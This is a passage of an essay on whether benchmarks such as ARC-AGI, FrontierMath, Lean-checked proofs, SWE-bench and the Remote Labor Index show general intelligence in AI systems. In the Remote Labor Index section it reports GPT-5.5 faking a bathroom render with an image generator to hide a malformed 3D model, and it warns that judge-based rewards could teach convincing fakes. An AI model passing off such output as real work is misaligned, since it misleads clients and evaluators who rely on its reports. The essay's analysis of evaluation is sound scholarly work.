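Chollet (2019) made a more general form of this complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can produce skill at a task by training a system on enough data that few situations are new to it, or by building in knowledge. As Hackett explains, the designers of a chess program can represent the board as numbers, so the program doesn't need to see. People have to use general abilities like perception and memory to play, because evolution didn't prepare them for chess.

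Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill was his answer to this problem, and his formula for it has four main components:

- Scope is the range of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems.
- Priors are what a system already knows about a task before it starts, including anything its developers built in.
- Experience is the practice or data that the system receives.
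- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system's priors and experience prepared it for.

For a given level of skill, the formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks in scope. The full version also weights different tasks and courses of training. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a new card game, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million. On this measure the first is far more intelligent, even though both play equally well.

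Nobody knows how to fairly measure the priors of a large language model, so Chollet tried to control them in the design of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which Lange (2020), in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, describes as innate abilities such as elementary geometry, arithmetic and physics. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples. If the design works, developers can't easily get a high score by adding built-in knowledge or training data.

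Not everyone accepts the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes the objection that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, though efficient learning is surely one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

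### Solving an ARC puzzle

Here is a small version of a puzzle that Hackett describes. P is a pink square, Y is a yellow square and a dot is an empty one.

```
Example input     Example output
P . . . .         P Y . . .
P P . . .         P P . . .
. . . . .         . . . . .
. . . P P         . . . P P
. . . . P         . . . Y P

Test input
. P P . .
. P . . .
. . . . .
. . . P .
P . P P .
```

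The pink squares stay where they are, so the rule must concern the yellow ones. A good guess is that three pink squares form an L, and yellow fills the gap to make a two-by-two block. This fits both groups, whereas putting yellow in the top right corner fits only the upper group, because yellow is at the bottom left in the lower one.

In the test grid, yellow therefore goes in the third column of the second and fourth rows. The single pink square at the bottom left isn't part of an L, so it doesn't change. A solver gets credit only if every square of the answer is right.

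### Three versions

ARC has had three versions, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles with examples | The same, with several rules or steps to combine | Games without instructions |
| Usual time for a person | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | About 7 minutes for an attempt |
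| Early score | About 20% (2020 competition) | 3.0% (May 2025) | 0.50% (March 2026) |
| Later score | 87.5% (December 2024) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules by experimenting, guess the goal and then reach it, over a series of levels that get harder.

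The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the machine takes a actions, the machine scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 100%. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more.

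The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only games in which at least two of the ten members of the public who tried them finished every level. The figure for h is also a median that excludes people who didn't complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the Foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

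### How the scores rose

The program that won the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 searched through combinations of hand-written operations until it found one that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles.

In 2024 a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% with a language model trained on many artificial practice puzzles. For each test puzzle, they also generated variants of its examples and trained the model a little more on those before asking for an answer, a method known as test-time training. Hackett objects that people don't need dozens of variants to understand a puzzle. He adds that the team discarded each adjusted model after its puzzle, so what it learned from one puzzle couldn't help with the next.

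OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 by using a great deal of computation during the test to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. By Hackett's account, 100 puzzles cost $456,000, and the text for each puzzle would have filled 55 Bibles. Hackett thinks OpenAI simply bought the score, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet as calling the result "a genuine breakthrough". Chollet's formula counts priors and experience, not computation, so the cost alone doesn't show that o3 learned inefficiently in his sense.

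Practice puzzles are a more serious problem for the test. A company can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles and attempt them, then check the attempts with a program and train the model on the successful ones. This is the training by reward described earlier. After millions of rounds, a private test puzzle may be new to the model but differ only slightly from many it has practised. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation says it believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it.

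Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had almost certainly met ARC material in training. The ARC Prize Foundation gave the model a puzzle as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is ARC's own colour code. The exposure isn't surprising, since many of the puzzles are public, and we don't know how many correct answers depended on it. But such exposure means that nobody can take 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of how well a model handles something new.

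The Foundation responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It released 25 games as a demonstration and kept back 110 harder ones, whose mechanics mostly don't appear in the demonstration.

### The two harnesses

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9% comes mainly from what the model could remember between moves. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. After each move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning that the model produces before an answer. The model could still read a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh every time. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part.

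OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September the Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its reasoning and summarised long histories, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the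 Standard harness.

Which score should count depends on what is being compared. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because they handle memory differently, and the Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions people are tested under, since human players can remember what they were thinking a move ago.

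Neither harness contains advice about the games, but some harnesses supply much of the strategy. The Foundation tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. The model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game. The 97.1% measures the researchers' strategy as well as the model, much as Roitblat would expect, and the strategy didn't carry over to the other game.

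### Practised puzzles or a general ability?

The task reading explains most of this history well. Before 2019 nobody had specified solving abstract grid puzzles as a task. Once Chollet published ARC, the task had agreed answers, instant marking, a set goal and a supply of examples, and developers could make more. The same thing happened with the Winograd schemas. In both cases the designers had looked for problems that a machine couldn't solve without a general ability, but publishing the test gave developers a narrower target.

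Success on one version also carried over poorly to the next. By March 2026 leading models did well on the grid puzzles, but the best scored 0.50% on the games. If they had acquired a general ability to learn new things, they would probably have scored higher. However, OpenAI's experiment suggests that part of the drop came from the official harness. Another part came from how the Foundation chooses tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and if designers look for games that current models can't play, the first scores will be low whatever else the models can do.

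Astra's result fits the goalpost reading better. The Foundation had predicted that even when machines solved the games, they would need many more actions than people, because they would learn less from each one. That prediction was wrong within six months. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Practice on the public games can't easily explain this, because the private games are so different.

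Astra's efficiency might still come from another kind of practice. Developers can invent games for training as well as puzzles, and outsiders don't know what Astra trained on. The action count covers only the experience a player gains inside the game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts earlier experience. People bring experience too, including years of handling objects and perhaps of playing video games. Until someone can estimate how much prior experience Astra and people each have, Astra's efficiency shows that it learns quickly once it starts playing, but not how much preparation that took.

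ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and that its target, the remaining gap between AI and people, would move. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, both of which will be much harder to score than a game with a final level.

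### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A vocabulary test would have very little if candidates could pass it by always choosing the longest option. For ARC, the question is whether a model that produces the right grid has understood the rule.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Someone who has understood the rule about L-shapes can do more than complete one grid. The researchers therefore asked five models to use each rule in five further ways:

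- write a program that applies the rule
- say which of five new input and output pairs follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much
- work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it

The three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids correctly. The five models passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

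Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a solver had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues allow for this, but they also report that models often stated a rule correctly and then contradicted it, which arithmetic doesn't explain. If a person did that, we would doubt that they had understood the rule.

But the researchers have no proper human results for comparison. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could complete its grid, so we don't know how often people would pass all five tests. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings to save money, and the models are older than Astra. The study gives good reason to doubt that a correct grid means the rule was understood, but it doesn't show how far people and current models differ.

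Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that there is an ability called intelligence for such tests to measure. They found that models with higher ARC scores were not reliably preferred by users or better at ordinary tasks such as answering questions. The comparison with users' preferences proves little, since people may prefer an answer for its tone. Their main argument is conceptual, that we can measure how well a system performs over a wide range of tasks, and how its performance falls as the tasks get harder, without supposing that one hidden quality produces the results.

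That fits the version of the task reading in which the concept of mind shrinks, because a broad enough collection of tasks would leave nothing more for "intelligence" to explain. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and those choices could favour work that is easy to score, as they did with the milestones.

### Held-out tests and human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a plan for better tests. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would test each faculty separately, using several tasks in different formats, so that skill at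 one kind of puzzle couldn't be mistaken for a general ability. They would keep the test items private, and an independent body would check the items and the results.

A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. Researchers could then say what percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition, a difference that a single average would hide. Researchers can't calculate these percentages from ARC-AGI-3's baseline, because it describes only the people who finished each level.

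So far this is a proposal. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are for imaginary systems, and they acknowledge large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence will therefore depend on its harness, which is awkward because a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

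Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, would object, much as Maudlin did to Chen's group, that outputs alone can't establish that a system reasons. Burnell's group chose to measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so their profiles wouldn't settle whether it reasons.

ARC's history suggests a further change to the plan. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had private test items too, but developers could still prepare for them because they knew what type of puzzle to expect. Hackett argues that the Foundation should have added undisclosed types of task instead of making the known type harder. In DeepMind's framework, that would mean publishing the list of faculties but keeping secret some of the types of task that test them. The human sample would then matter even more, because a low score on an unfamiliar type of task means little if most people would fail it too.

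## What does machine mathematics show?

Benchmark designers have to hide the answers, but research mathematics includes problems nobody has solved, so a model that solves one can't have read the solution. Mathematics has also stood for pure thought since antiquity, and Plato wanted the future rulers of his ideal city to study it for ten years before philosophy. Yet a person or a program can check a finished proof step by step, by rule, without the insight needed to find it.

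Besides proving claims that someone has already stated, mathematicians choose problems, form concepts and judge which results matter. The Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, involved all of these. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann took up the problem of how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a formula that estimates it. He connected this with a function now called the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane, and showed that the points where the function equals zero determine how far the count strays. He then guessed that all these points, apart from one well-understood series, lie on a single straight line. Later mathematicians judged that the guess mattered, and many published results that assume it. Of all these activities, only proving the guess has a test of success that a program can apply.

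### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. A user writes a statement and a proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) :
    2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 m n).symm
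```

The first two lines state that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third line proves it using a library theorem, that 2 * (m + n) equals 2 * m + 2 * n, and ".symm" reverses that equation. If the statement ended in 2 * (m * n) instead, the third line would no longer match it and Lean would reject the file.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes a large outer program that translates what the user wrote, including shortcuts, into a very plain logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation, much as an auditor can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Programmers have written kernels in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

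Human checking can be much less conclusive. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that there is no tighter way to stack equal spheres than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years of review, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to check it with older software of the same kind as Lean, and the project took until 2014.

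Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people care about. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to exclude zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will certify that the statement is false. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has verified a proof. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

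### From the olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs for the olympiad problems in ordinary language, without formal checking. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that earned a gold medal that year. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The problems were new, but the people who set them had already solved them.

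That is also true of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set, after Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, since a very good solver would have scored far more than 5% on the original set just by solving the problems that had no errors.

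Astra did much worse on problems nobody had solved. Epoch gave it 68 of the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget for each, and it solved two. In one respect that is the more impressive result, because no person had solved either. But it also shows how much easier a problem is when somebody has already established that known methods can solve it.

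Checking whether a solution is new is different from checking whether it is correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published work that Bloom had missed. OpenAI had a stronger claim by May 2026, when one of its language models resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

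### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how about a hundred copies of an OpenAI model first spent some 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI then set about 10,000 copies to work on Navier–Stokes. These copies exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 more hours.

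Outsiders have confirmed the proof's logic. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. The dispute is about the statement that was proved. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Nobody outside their team had checked it when they announced it.

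Mathematicians also complained that they couldn't learn anything from OpenAI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his research, told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Roughly one problem in eleven therefore led to a published result, though the model may have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to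 list the failures as well.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated an argument there and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. An independent panel of mathematicians advised the company on the release but didn't endorse the findings.

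Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious mistakes. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that only seven seemed relevant to him and that Lean had verified just one. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. Bauerschmidt and Douglas could both be right, since an important theorem can have an unreadable proof.

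### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after going through Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

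This verification is far stronger than what the olympiad answers received, but it doesn't explain the proof. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. As of early December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

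Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true meant explaining why, because nobody could check a proof without following it. This supports the task reading. A proof used to be excellent evidence that its author understood something, and examiners and journals relied on that. If a program can certify a proof that its human author can't explain, then the proof alone never showed understanding.

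### Cleverness and the magic trick

In December 2025, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that current tools could reach true general intelligence and proposed calling what they have "artificial general cleverness" instead. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* describes this as the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means, which may be random, depend on raw computing power or come from the training data. Many attempts fail, but strict checking filters out the failures. Tao thinks cleverness and intelligence usually go together in people but not in AI. He found the result both impressive and disappointing, and compared it to a magic trick, where awe can fade or turn into technical respect once we learn how it was done.

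The comparison with a magic trick doesn't fit a proof very well. Learning how a magician saws someone in half shows us that nobody was sawn in half, but a proof is still valid after we learn how a model found it. Knowing a mathematician's method doesn't usually lower our opinion of them either. Euclid showed that no finite list of primes is complete by multiplying all the numbers on the list and adding one, since no prime on the list divides the result exactly. His proof still seems ingenious after we understand how it works.

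Learning how a system works should lower our opinion of it when the method shows where the system would fail, as Kasparov's discovery about Deep Blue did. The method Tao describes, random attempts with a strict filter, depends on the filter, so we have good reason to expect less from the same systems where nothing can reject their bad ideas. His description is a weaker reason to deny that their mathematical work is intelligent, especially as he grants that their cleverness is general.

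In a March 2026 paper, Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, said more about what might be missing. Experienced mathematicians sense whether an argument is good before they check it, which Klowden and Tao call its smell. A proof smells right partly because the reader can see which steps matter most and why the result is true. They warned that a model trained only for formal correctness might write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. Gómez-Serrano made much the same complaint six months later. Klowden and Tao also wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI. That looked doubtful by September, even though people had picked the problem.

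Klowden and Tao argue that anyone who gives human thought a permanent special status will end up with a "god of the gaps", defending an ever-shorter list of things machines can't do. They name one test that still separated people from machines when they wrote, the ability to explain and defend the thinking behind a proof, and ask whether we would change the test again if machines passed it. (Alpöge would partly fail this test on his own theorem.) They suspect that some of our own abilities are not much more sophisticated than the algorithms that copy them, which is the shrinking version of the task reading. But they end by putting human and artificial intelligence in the same category, like planets with none at the centre. That is hard to reconcile with Tao's suggestion three months earlier that machines have cleverness in place of intelligence.

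### The case that the machines understand mathematics

People who think so can point out that AI systems couldn't have imitated these proofs, because nobody had written them before. Memorisation, which might explain a bar exam result, can't explain the solution of a problem that no expert had been able to solve.

Brute force can't explain it either. Suppose a proof needs a hundred steps and each step offers ten plausible continuations. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote about 10¹¹ words and pieces of words on Navier–Stokes. Choosing steps blindly and checking the result at the end would have given them practically no chance, so they must have had some way to tell promising directions from hopeless ones. In an earlier interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao called this a sense of smell and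 said AI lacked it. He added that AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, had something like it for positions in Go and chess.

Human mathematicians also work by trial and error, borrowing methods from other problems and throwing away most of what they try. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, it had a gap that took him more than a year to repair. If we call this process understanding when Wiles does it, we need a reason to call it filtered guesswork when a machine does.

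The Riemann hypothesis is also a counterexample to the complaint that people notice only the milestones that happened to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In March, Tao said he was "pretty sure" that solving it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas (interview quoted in Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Anyone who accepted that in March and now says the problem needed only cleverness is moving the goalposts.

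I think this argument defeats the claim that the machines only imitate, but the task reading doesn't depend on that claim. A system that practises against a test can find things nobody has written down, as AlphaGo did in its second game against Lee Sedol. The argument is stronger against the assumption that a machine without understanding was about as likely to succeed as one with it, because a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing is a large part of what people mean by understanding a subject as varied as mathematics. Defenders of the task reading can still say that practice on checkable problems produces this sense only for checkable problems.

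### Choosing problems and forming concepts

In the two most famous cases, people chose the problem. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved something related. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis himself, and also the approach, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

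The 722 manuscripts may include problems that a machine chose. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, inventing questions is easy, and Buzzard's seven out of thirty suggests that producing results a specialist cares about is harder.

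The start-up Axiom Math makes a bolder claim for its agents, which translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean. A member of its staff says that the agents found tasks for themselves along the way. Its chief executive, Carina Hong, says that they picked up "taste" on their own (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and the agents were choosing among pieces of a book that people had already written.

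Developers will find it harder to train models for this work than for proving, because they lack an easy test of success and a large stock of examples. Klowden and Tao note that a program can't easily check whether a problem is well motivated, and that mathematicians mostly publish their successful proofs, not the false starts and changes of plan that led to them.

The evidence on concepts is still thin. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that early reviewers say a core idea of the proof is to take methods developed for the Weil conjectures, a set of related statements proved in the twentieth century, and carry them over to the whole numbers. That sounds like the new connection Tao expected, but Alpöge chose the general direction, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the rest was new or whether Alpöge or Claude contributed it.

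On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of the same hypothesis. It is about 940 pages long, and he had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and says it takes a completely different approach. If both proofs hold up, mathematicians will be able to compare them by seeing which one contains ideas that they go on to use elsewhere.

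## How do the same systems do on work without a fixed score?

The task reading predicts that if machines reached the milestones because developers could train and test them against a score, they should do worse on work that has none. This is awkward to test, because researchers need some measure of success to say that a system has done worse. Most ask experienced people to judge each result. These verdicts still produce numbers, but each can take hours and another expert may dispute it, so developers couldn't have used them as a reward millions of times.

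### One patch, two judges

The cleanest test is to judge the same work in a different way. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one such test using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a patch, which a program tests. In a real project, people called maintainers decide which patches to accept.

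For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would therefore get 50%.

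Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have been rejected. The only problem with some was poor style, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original fault, and the tests should have caught both of these failures. The gap therefore comes partly from weak tests and only partly from standards that nobody had turned into tests.

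METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. METR saw signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year. When METR counted only models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

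Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

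OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* audits SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind, and attributes the strictness of the tests to how they were written. Programmers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, so a test may require details that aren't in the problem description.

This affects METR's figure, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found one exception. OpenAI chose its problems because models had failed them, so its rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But if overly strict tests are common, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

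### Projects that a client would pay for

Fixing bugs is a small part of a programmer's job, and programming is one job among many. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements and jewellery designs. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the version a professional delivered. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

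Evaluators compare an AI system's version of a project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best system met the standard on 2.5% of projects. *RLI* attributes 45.6% of the failures to poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% to incomplete work, such as a video that stops early. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files were involved in 17.6%, and a failure could belong to more than one group. A simple program could detect an empty file or a video of the wrong length, so some of the failures were easy to check for.

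By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved that rate, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who expect machines to keep passing supposed limits can point to this sixfold rise in under a year on work that is hard to score.

The models had help that earlier ones lacked, though. The Center gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and a budget of $50 or $150 instead of the original $30. It also added a second agent that examined each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This feedback was a rough substitute for the missing score. The Center didn't report how the same models do without these additions, so we can't tell how much of the rise came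 from the models themselves.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge until its acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two models that weren't used in the tuning.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator. To catch this, an AI judge has to open the 3D file in the right application and inspect it, and current AI systems are still poor at using such software. The judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But a developer who used its scores as a training reward would risk teaching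 a model to make convincing fakes.

Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The reported agreement is therefore little evidence of consensus on what a client would accept, though agreement will mean more as the acceptance rate approaches half.

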